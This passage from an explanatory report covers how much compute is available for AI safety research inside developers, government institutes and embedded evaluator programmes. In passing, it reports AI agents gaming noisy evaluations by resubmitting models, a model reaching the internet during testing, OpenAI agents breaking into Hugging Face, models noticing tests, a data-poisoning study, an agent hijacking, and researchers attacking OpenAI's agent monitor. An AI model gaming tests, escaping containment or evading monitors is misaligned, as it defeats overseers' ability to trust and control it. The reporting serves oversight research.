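The second study, from August 2026, set agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They trained each proposed method for about 30 minutes on one H200, a chip with the H100's computing speed and more memory. Each agent used about $4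 of inference an hour, so a full run on one problem cost up to:

5 agents × 48 hours × $4 = $960

The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all runs. If each method had one full training session, training took about 800 H200-hours, roughly a quarter of what the smallest ACCESS tier provides on DeltaAI. This estimate excludes the compute for testing the trained models and for running the other models that checked the agents' work.

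For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. On seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

Testing with little compute limited what the study could detect. To check that a method had not damaged a model's general abilities, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used three tests of 200 to 300 questions each. At that size, a method failed only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten reported cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every method passed. Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting the same model to try to get a better score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods excluded for cheating.

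Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried the approach on a much larger model, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to improve. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent had been optimising for that audit, so the score may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved elsewhere.

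### What needs frontier-scale compute

Much safety research needs only a few GPUs because the models it uses fit in their memory. Each parameter usually takes up two bytes, so a 4-billion-parameter model needs 8 gigabytes and fits easily on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes. A 72-billion-parameter model needs 144 gigabytes, so holding it takes at least two H100s, and training it takes considerably more. Researchers with this kind of hardware can develop training methods, look for concepts inside open models and build new tests.

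Experiments on small models cannot settle whether a method works on large ones. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted it poorly, and they tried it in only one way, so this result doesn't show that small-scale safety research is generally unreliable. The gains in the August study carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, but these were still far smaller than frontier models.

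Some work needs access to a frontier model but not much compute by a developer's standards. Outside testers can evaluate a released model over the internet without owning any GPUs, if someone pays for the tokens. The Claude Opus 4.8 experiment used very little training data, but only Anthropic, or someone it gave access, could have run it.

Evaluations need more compute when the behaviour they test for takes a long time to appear. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that some failures may emerge only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Safety research could then progress more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. Monitoring can also require a lot of compute, since it uses inference for as long as a model has customers.

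Experiments that change how a large model is trained from the start need the most compute. To find out whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer, researchers must train at least two models, one with the material and one without. Training both with 10²⁴ operations each, well below the largest training runs, would take about 2.2 million H100 hours and cost $4.4 million at $2 an hour. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's research and development chips could have done this in about two and a half hours.

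## Compute for government institutes and outside safety researchers

An unreleased model usually runs only on its developer's chips, so outside researchers and government institutes need the developer's permission and some of its computing capacity to test it, however much money they have. An institute's budget is therefore a poor guide to how much it can test.

### Government institutes

In 2025 AISI reported funding of £66 million a year. At $1.30 to the pound and $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 43 million GPU-hours, slightly less than Isambard-AI could supply in a year. AISI also pays its staff and funds outside research from this money, so it can afford far fewer hours.

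AISI can also use public machines. In a policy paper on national computing, the UK government commits to guaranteeing "dedicated compute access" for AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British start-ups, but it doesn't give an amount for either. BriCS, the University of Bristol centre that runs the Isambard-AI supercomputer, says in *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* that start-ups the unit supports can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours on the machine, or about 2% of what it can supply in a year.

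AISI has used Isambard-AI for a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, according to BriCS's *UK Sovereign AI*. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text in a model's training data to make the model misbehave later. The researchers trained models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 planted documents were enough at every size they tried. A common rule of thumb gives the computation needed to train one model:

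operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 2 × 10²² operations, or roughly 22,500 H100 hours at 25% utilisation. A public machine suits this kind of research because researchers need to train their own models from scratch, and these can be much smaller than frontier models.

AISI's tests of closed models depend on the developers. OpenAI has described an incident in which one of its models reached the public internet while AISI was testing its models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. OpenAI had supplied the models with reduced safeguards, a configuration that ordinary customers don't get.

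The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a much smaller budget, based on the available figures. Congress allowed up to $10 million to set it up in fiscal year 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Even if CAISI had spent all of that on renting GPUs, it would have got only about 5 million GPU-hours.

But CAISI has found serious problems with what was probably very little compute. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts found two new security flaws and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. Their attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using. To find it, they needed early access and expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents. OpenAI provided the access under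 a voluntary agreement and could have declined.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety over three years. The contracts cover risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and they let the AI Office buy evaluations from specialists instead of building every test itself.

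The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers to give evaluation teams adequate compute, including enough for long runs and repeats, but evaluators and developers may disagree about what is adequate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complain that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms.

In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute. That averages C$10 million a year, enough to rent about 3.6 million GPU-hours if the institute bought nothing else. Part of the money supports research at universities, which can also apply for time on Canada's public computing systems.

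### Grants, clusters and credits

AISI leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon Web Services also contributed up to £5 million in computing credits. In February 2026 the UK government announced that the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI among the new contributors, and that the first round would support 60 projects in eight countries.

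If those 60 projects had shared all the AWS credits equally, each would have received about £83,000, or roughly 54,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. That is more than twice what ACCESS's Accelerate tier provides on DeltaAI. AWS often charges more than $2 per H100-hour, so the credits would buy fewer hours. Projects also need different amounts of compute, and a mathematician working on a proof may use no GPUs at all.

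The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has given safety researchers free use of a cluster with 256 A100s. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, so the cluster could provide roughly 700,000 H100 hours in a year of continuous use.

In the United States, the first call of the NAIRR pilot in 2024 favoured projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Safety researchers can also apply through NAIRR's ordinary tiers, where their projects compete with other AI projects.

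California may add another public source of compute. SB 53, a state law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and equitable AI. The consortium's plan is due by 1 January 2027, and the CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. Building the cluster would require further decisions and much more money, so SB 53 alone doesn't give researchers any compute.

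Developers' own credit programmes are usually much smaller. OpenAI's programme for outside researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits, with reviews every three months. At $10 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 100 million tokens, enough for one full-length attempt at AISI's simulated networks. At the lower price implied by AISI's hacking tests, it would buy enough for about eight attempts. Either amount could support a small study of a model's answers, but not a long test of what the model can do as an agent.

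OpenAI has also run a grant programme for cybersecurity research. According to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), it reviewed over 1,000 applications in two years and funded 28 projects, fewer than 3%. The company then added microgrants, in the form of credits, for researchers to try out ideas quickly.

Anthropic gives more to its fellows, who spend several months on safety research. It has offered each fellow about $15,000 a month for compute. Over four months that would rent 30,000 GPU-hours, more than ACCESS's Accelerate limit on DeltaAI. But the fellows work with Anthropic's researchers, so the programme adds to safety research without making it more independent.

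### What the developer controls

A developer that supplies an evaluator's compute can affect the result without meaning to. It sets a rate limit, the number of tokens the tester may use per minute, and decides how long the test can last. Together these determine how many times the tester can try each task:

attempts per task = tokens per minute × minutes available ÷ (tasks × tokens per attempt)

Take the earlier example of ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, with 10 million tokens per attempt, and suppose the developer gives the testers one week and a limit of 200,000 tokens per minute. They get:

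200,000 × 10,080 ÷ (100 × 10 million) ≈ 2 attempts per task

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has about a 90% chance of failing both times in two attempts, and about a 60% chance of failing every time in ten. Completing the original plan would take five weeks. The testers could instead drop most of the tasks or reduce the token budget, but either choice might hide an ability the model has.

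Technical problems can reduce the number of attempts further. In a comment on the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone involved in an early collaboration between Anthropic and METR recalled that it was hard to keep the model running while Anthropic rebuilt its systems, and that both organisations kept changing their contact people. The commenter proposed that whenever at least ten people at a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too. That would let METR start earlier, though that person's access might still have a low rate limit.

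The developer also chooses which version of the model to provide. Outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and attempts to escape control, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, and the behaviour behind the break-in had arisen much earlier in development. Apollo adds that a model may do harm inside the developer long before release.

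Testing ten checkpoints takes about ten times as much compute as testing one, unless the testers use a version of the evaluation that needs less compute for most of them. Earlier access therefore helps little if the testers still have only enough compute for one full test.

Depth of access also matters because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research (2026) explains that testers can look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Developers often hide the full chain of thought from customers. A tester without it could run ten times as many attempts and still not know whether the model behaved well only because it had noticed the test.

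Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. Giving evaluators a budget for tokens would solve only part of that problem.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could study training and internal use as well as finished models.

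Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, while the non-profits it was talking to would use their own funding. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. These sums cover safety work in general, so they don't show how much compute the evaluators will get.

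METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most extensive. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing one review on 20 October and the other on 5 November.

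Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. It is developing three tiers, and METR has the highest, the only one that resembles an employee's access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It reviews one chapter of the risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

On 22 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

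Some outside safety researchers receive compute as part of their terms with a developer. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI will cover the cost of compute and provide devices and workspace. Transluce's staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, read the models' raw chains of thought, and run some of their own tests. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further access they request.

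Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to control them. OpenAI has promised the team the "tools and compute needed" for independent testing, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The team will be able to query checkpoints from partway through training, but only for agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

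METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will use its own software to monitor training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

| Evaluator and host | People and time | Announced terms on compute |
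|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Company hardware and internal systems |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | The compute needed for independent testing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI pays |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | "Agreed" resources |

These terms don't specify how much compute evaluators will receive or how quickly. Speed could matter a great deal because an embedded evaluator's jobs may join the company's internal queue. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluations waited longest even though they needed few GPUs. An evaluator with six weeks at OpenAI would lose a large part of the pilot if a product launch took priority for two weeks.

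The terms also don't specify what evaluators may do with the compute. METR has argued that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Such an employee might retrain a model with one reward changed to see whether its bad behaviour disappears. An evaluator who can only query existing checkpoints can measure the behaviour but can't run that experiment.

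Evaluators also need compute to read records. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete. An agent that reads 100,000 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each processes 10 billion tokens, which cost $100,000 at $10 per million. Checking its conclusions with a second agent could double the cost, and people would still have to examine the important cases.

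### Independence and unreleased models

Critics say an evaluator can't be independent if the company it examines controls the work. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can request redactions to their report. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, although a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings. Apollo Research can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that these conditions give the company too much say over what the evaluators can investigate.

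In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

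Commercial ties raise a separate concern. Accenture had a joint business group with Anthropic before it became an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

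Free compute creates a weaker form of the same conflict. METR acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have provided access and tokens for its work. An evaluator that relies on this support may hesitate to publish a finding that could end it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and developers as lopsided, partly because there are no uniform rules.

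The main reply is that outsiders have no other way to run an unreleased model. A developer has good reason not to copy the weights to a university cluster, where they might be easier to steal. Even with the weights, an evaluator would have to work with the company's systems to test risks that depend on its monitoring, training methods and internal rules.

Access on restrictive terms can still produce useful evidence. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. In October METR reported that they had found several new weaknesses. They probably learned more about that system than a large team could have from outside the company.

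This reply justifies using the developer's machines, but the developer doesn't have to decide how much compute each test gets. The two sides could agree on a minimum number of tokens or GPU-hours before work begins, and a government or foundation could pay for them. Either could afford a $100,000 evaluation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports part of this approach by calling on governments and industry to ensure that evaluators have funding and sufficient access to frontier models.

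Outside funding would remove the financial dependence, but the developer would still have to set aside chips during a shortage. Without a binding agreement or a law, the developer could delay or refuse the work. Transluce plans to report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. This will let readers judge whether a gap in the findings came from the evaluators' choices or OpenAI's, though disclosure alone won't fill the gap.

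### Amounts in a common unit

The table converts published amounts into estimated H100 hours at $2 each, using exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.15 to the euro and $0.72 to the Canadian dollar. The figures for the four government bodies are upper limits that assume they spend all the money on chips, which none of them does. Credits for a developer's models buy tokens at retail prices, so they probably pay for less chip time than the table shows. The table omits embedded evaluators because their announced terms contain no amounts. The last column shows how long OpenAI's research and development chips at the end of 2025 would take to supply the same number of hours.

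| Source | Published amount | H100 hours (estimate) | Time on OpenAI's R&D chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, one year | £66 million | At most 43 million | 2 days |
| Canada's institute, five years | C$50 million | At most 18 million | 20 hours |
| EU technical contracts, three years | About €9 million | At most 5.2 million | 6 hours |
| US institute, fiscal year 2024 | Up to $10 million | At most 5 million | 5.6 hours |
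| Alignment Project, AWS credits | Up to £5 million | 3.3 million | 3.6 hours |
| One start-up on Isambard-AI | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | 1 million | 67 minutes |
| Center for AI Safety's cluster, one year | 256 A100s | 700,000 | 47 minutes |
| One Anthropic fellow, four months | About $60,000 | 30,000 | 2 minutes |
| OpenAI credits for one researcher | Up to $1,000 | 500 | 2 seconds |

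## What developers disclose about their safety compute

Government institutes and outside researchers have little compute compared with frontier developers, so most of the compute used for safety work is probably inside the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic published a direct measurement showing that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety. OpenAI's disclosures instead concern the cost of monitoring and pauses in training.

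### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September, five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The publication covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

Anthropic's compute measurement covers 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and therefore calls its figures conservative.

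This rule affects mixed runs like the one that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Anthropic would count none of such a run's compute towards the 6% if it judged that the run served both aims equally, but would presumably count all of it if it judged safety to be the main aim.

The other 94% is nearly 16 times the compute used for safety. It includes the evenly mixed work, so not all of it went to making models stronger.

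One week is a small sample. A large training run can take up much of a company's research compute, so the safety share may fall when one starts and rise when it ends, even if the safety teams' work doesn't change. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly and have embedded evaluators monitor them. Regular publication would show whether July was typical. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together.

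### What the 12% means

Anthropic also reported that about 12% of the compute for research that AI carries out itself went to safety. Soni, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all describe the figure this way, but some other press accounts misread it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12% to be the share of all research and development compute used for AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring".

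Anthropic measured its monitoring separately, by how much the monitors check and stop rather than by how much compute they use. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and a monitoring system screened every action before an agent took it. The system blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and flagged one or two in every thousand. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

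Together, the 6% and the 12% limit how much compute AI-driven research can have used. If it used a fraction x of all research and development compute, safety's share of the remaining research was:

safety share of other research = (0.06 − 0.12x) ÷ (1 − x)

| AI-driven research's share of R&D compute | Safety's share of other research |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0% |

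AI-driven research used at most about half of the total, since a share can't be negative. Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development doesn't narrow this range, because the estimate is for August and measures work rather than compute.

The safety share may be higher in AI-driven research because safety projects suit agents well, or because people still direct the largest training jobs, which have little to do with safety. Either way, the 12% covers only part of the company's research, so the 6% is the better measure of the overall safety share.

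### From research compute to all compute

Anthropic's 6% leaves out the chips that serve customers. Including them takes one multiplication:

safety share of all compute = safety share of R&D compute × R&D share of all compute

The July measurement gives the first factor. The second, the share of compute used for research and development, has to be assumed, and 50% to 73% is a reasonable range. The lower end is based on OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025. The upper end is based on Anthropic's filing for its share offering, in which serving paying customers took 27% of compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026. Counting the other 73% as research and development is probably too high, because it includes serving free users.

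The table applies these assumptions to a quarter with $10 billion of compute spending, slightly more than Epoch AI reports for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

| R&D share of all compute | Basis | Safety share of all compute | Safety compute in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI's approximate split in 2025 | 3.0% | $300 million |
| 60% | Anthropic's reported split in 2025 | 3.6% | $360 million |
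| 66% | Anthropic in early 2026, without paying or free users | 4.0% | $400 million |
| 73% | Anthropic in early 2026, without paying users | 4.4% | $440 million |

Rounding widens the range a little. If "about 6%" means anything from 5.5% to 6.5%, the safety share of all compute is between 2.8% and 4.7%.

The dollar amounts are less certain than the percentages because they depend on the assumptions that the sample week was typical of the quarter, that an hour of safety compute cost as much as any other hour, and that all spending on compute and infrastructure bought chip time. Anthropic paid much higher prices for short-term capacity that quarter, so it got fewer hours per dollar than it would have earlier.

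Even so, the amount is large compared with the resources available outside the developers. At $2 per GPU-hour, $300 million to $440 million would buy 150 million to 220 million GPU-hours, or 12 to 18 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a quarter. The dollar amount is also 14 to 20 times AISI's entire budget for a quarter, including salaries and grants.

As far as outsiders can tell, the 6% is not a fixed allocation. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as one resource that all its workloads share. The chips are also largely interchangeable. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview, describes the company using Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips "fungibly". Managers can therefore give a safety team more chips at short notice, and take them away just as quickly when customers need them.

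### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a system to monitor its riskiest work. According to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026), the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the added cost.

The figure is therefore not 20% of OpenAI's compute, and it is separate from the 20% that the company pledged to alignment research in 2023. To convert it into a share of all compute, we need to know how much of the company's work the system covers. If c is the fraction covered, measured before adding the monitoring, then:

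monitoring share of all compute = 0.2c ÷ (1 + 0.2c)

| Work covered | Monitoring's share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

Even with complete coverage the share stays below 20%, because the monitoring adds to the total.

OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the monitoring system ran all year and covered a tenth of OpenAI's other compute, it would cost about $1 billion of the $50 billion. Anthropic's estimated safety compute comes to $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's $1 billion would pay for checking models while they work, whereas most of Anthropic's spending pays for research and tests.

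Monitoring compute also rises and falls with the amount of work it covers. If OpenAI doubled its riskiest training, it would use roughly twice as much compute to monitor it. If OpenAI stopped that training, the monitoring would stop too, even though stopping may be the more cautious choice.

### Pauses and reassigned compute

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer on the latest models it planned to release, while it hardened and red-teamed its research systems. Its largest planned frontier run was still on hold, and it was running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

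*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety. Resources can mean staff as well as chips, and readers can't tell from a shift alone how much compute safety work receives. Suppose a company moves 5% of its total compute from training to safety. Safety's share would more than triple if it started at 2% (rising to 7%), but would grow by only half if it started at 10% (rising to 15%).

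Both companies made further statements in late November. METR had reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had already promised a report on the company's pace, along with new safety and security measures, "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

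By 1 December Anthropic had decided to delay the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and had lost ground to competitors as a result. It presented the suspension as a choice it had to make without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

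A delay frees chips, but safety researchers don't necessarily get them. Take a company with 100 units of research and development compute, of which safety uses 6 and a planned pre-training run would use 20. If the company delays the run, the result depends on where those 20 units go:

| New use of the 20 units | Safety compute | Total R&D compute | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other capability research | 6 | 100 | 6% |
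| Serving customers | 6 | 80 | 7.5% |
| Safety research | 26 | 100 | 26% |

If the chips go to customers, the safety share rises by a quarter even though the safety teams have no more compute than before. The effect may also be temporary, because if the run starts six weeks late but uses the same amount of compute, the company's total for capability research may hardly change over the following year.

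A cautious decision to suspend work can temporarily reduce risk while also lowering a company's measured safety compute. OpenAI's suspension covered evaluation, which Anthropic counts as safety work. Some of those evaluations may have tested ordinary performance, but any tests for dangerous abilities would have stopped as well.

### Developers inside larger companies

Business Today reports Anthropic's view that other developers could publish comparable measurements, although no standard method exists yet. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs would find it harder than Anthropic to choose the total against which to measure safety compute, because each uses only part of its parent company's chips, as Epoch AI notes. If a laboratory used one million of its parent's four million chips and gave 40,000 of that million to safety, the safety share would be 4% of the laboratory's compute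 but 1% of the parent's.

SpaceXAI raises a similar problem because Anthropic rents roughly 0.3 million of the 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two Colossus sites. The same 40,000 chips would be 2.9% of the sites' total capacity but 3.6% of the roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents left for SpaceXAI. The rented chips should count only toward Anthropic's total, so that a comparison of the two companies doesn't count them twice.

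### Why the figures can't be ranked

A reader who lined up the published numbers might conclude that OpenAI, at 20%, does over three times as much for safety as Anthropic, at 6%. The numbers don't support any such ranking:

| Disclosure | What it describes | Total or baseline | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | Safety work | All AI R&D compute | One week in July 2026 |
| Anthropic, about 12% | Safety work | Compute for AI-driven R&D | The same week |
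| OpenAI, about 20% | Extra cost of monitoring | Compute cost of the monitored work | Announced in August 2026 |
| OpenAI, two weeks | Pause in some reinforcement learning | None | Announced in August 2026 |
| Anthropic, six weeks | Delay to pre-training | None | Reported on 1 December 2026 |

A single company could truthfully publish several of these percentages at once. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. They illustrate this with an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for research that doesn't advance capabilities, such as safety research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for safeguard classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Another 7% sits idle. That company could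 describe its safety compute in at least four ways:

| Description | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research as a share of all compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Safety research as a share of R&D compute | 4 ÷ (64 + 4) | 5.9% |
| Safety research and classifiers as a share of all compute | (4 + 4) ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Classifiers as an extra cost of serving customers | 4 ÷ 19 | 21% |

The 5.9% and the 21% are close to the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, but both describe the same imaginary company and neither is an estimate for a real developer. They differ only because they use different totals, which shows how much that choice can change the result.

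Companies may resist giving the detail needed for a comparison. McCandlish said Anthropic had redacted much of METR's November report because the causes of its faster progress were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. A full list of projects with their compute might reveal the same things. Totals for a few broad categories would reveal much less and be enough to make two companies' figures comparable.

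### Does other work contain hidden safety compute?

Anthropic argues that its 6% figure understates its safety effort because work split evenly between safety and capability is counted as capability work. It also says that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, and that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large frontier model.

If Anthropic resembles the companies that Denain and Wu studied, the size of its final training runs explains only a little of its low safety share. Final runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of those companies' research and development compute spending. Excluding the same proportion from Anthropic's total would raise its safety share from 6% to between 6.6% and 7.8%. Final runs would have to take up half of the total for the share to reach 12%. Large experimental runs could account for some of the difference, but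 they are also capability research that the company chose to fund.

Mixed work could matter more. If m is the percentage of research and development compute that went to evenly mixed work, and safety gets credit for half of it, then:

adjusted safety share = 6% + m ÷ 2

If 10% of research and development compute was mixed, the adjusted share would be 11%. Mixed compute would have to make up 28% of all research and development compute for the adjusted share to reach 20%. Readers could calculate the adjusted share if Anthropic published the mixed share, m, alongside the 6% figure.

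Other corrections would lower the share, because research that a company classes as safety can also make its models more capable. If an average of one fifth of the value of the work behind the 6% came from better capabilities, counting only the safety part would reduce the share to 4.8%. Work split evenly between safety and capabilities would offset this reduction if it used just 2.4% of research and development compute, so Anthropic's description of its figures as conservative is plausible, though not proven.

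Counting part of mixed work as safety work also doesn't show why the company did it. Companies train models to follow instructions because customers prefer models that do, and they would pay for most of this training even if it had no safety benefit. The training may still prevent harm, but it is poor evidence of how a company ranks safety against its other aims.

A company under pressure to raise its safety share would also have a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary between safety and capability work is too fuzzy to classify everything correctly. They propose counting doubtful work as capability because they want to limit the compute that goes into stronger models, and a company could evade the limit if doubtful work counted as safety. The rule suits that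 purpose, but it can exclude real safety research from the safety share, so a low share under it is weak evidence that a company neglects safety.

Companies also incur safety costs that would not count toward any share of research compute. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, cited its heavy internal spending on compute to accelerate AI research. Amodei replied by citing steps that included aggressive filtering for biological risks and a delay to the company's Mythos model. Thezvi agrees that these steps were expensive. Neither gives safety researchers more compute, because the filters run mostly during inference, when people use a model, and a delay reduces sales rather than using GPU-hours.

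The remaining claim is that safety research needs less compute. Many safety experiments run on a few GPUs, but retraining a large model to test a safety method takes more. Developers could provide better evidence by reporting how much compute their safety teams requested, how much they received and how long their jobs waited. If the teams got nearly everything they asked for within a few hours, a share of 6% would fit the claim. Frequent refusals or long waits would count against it. The requests might still understate the need, because researchers who expect a refusal may plan smaller experiments.

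## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and other indirect evidence

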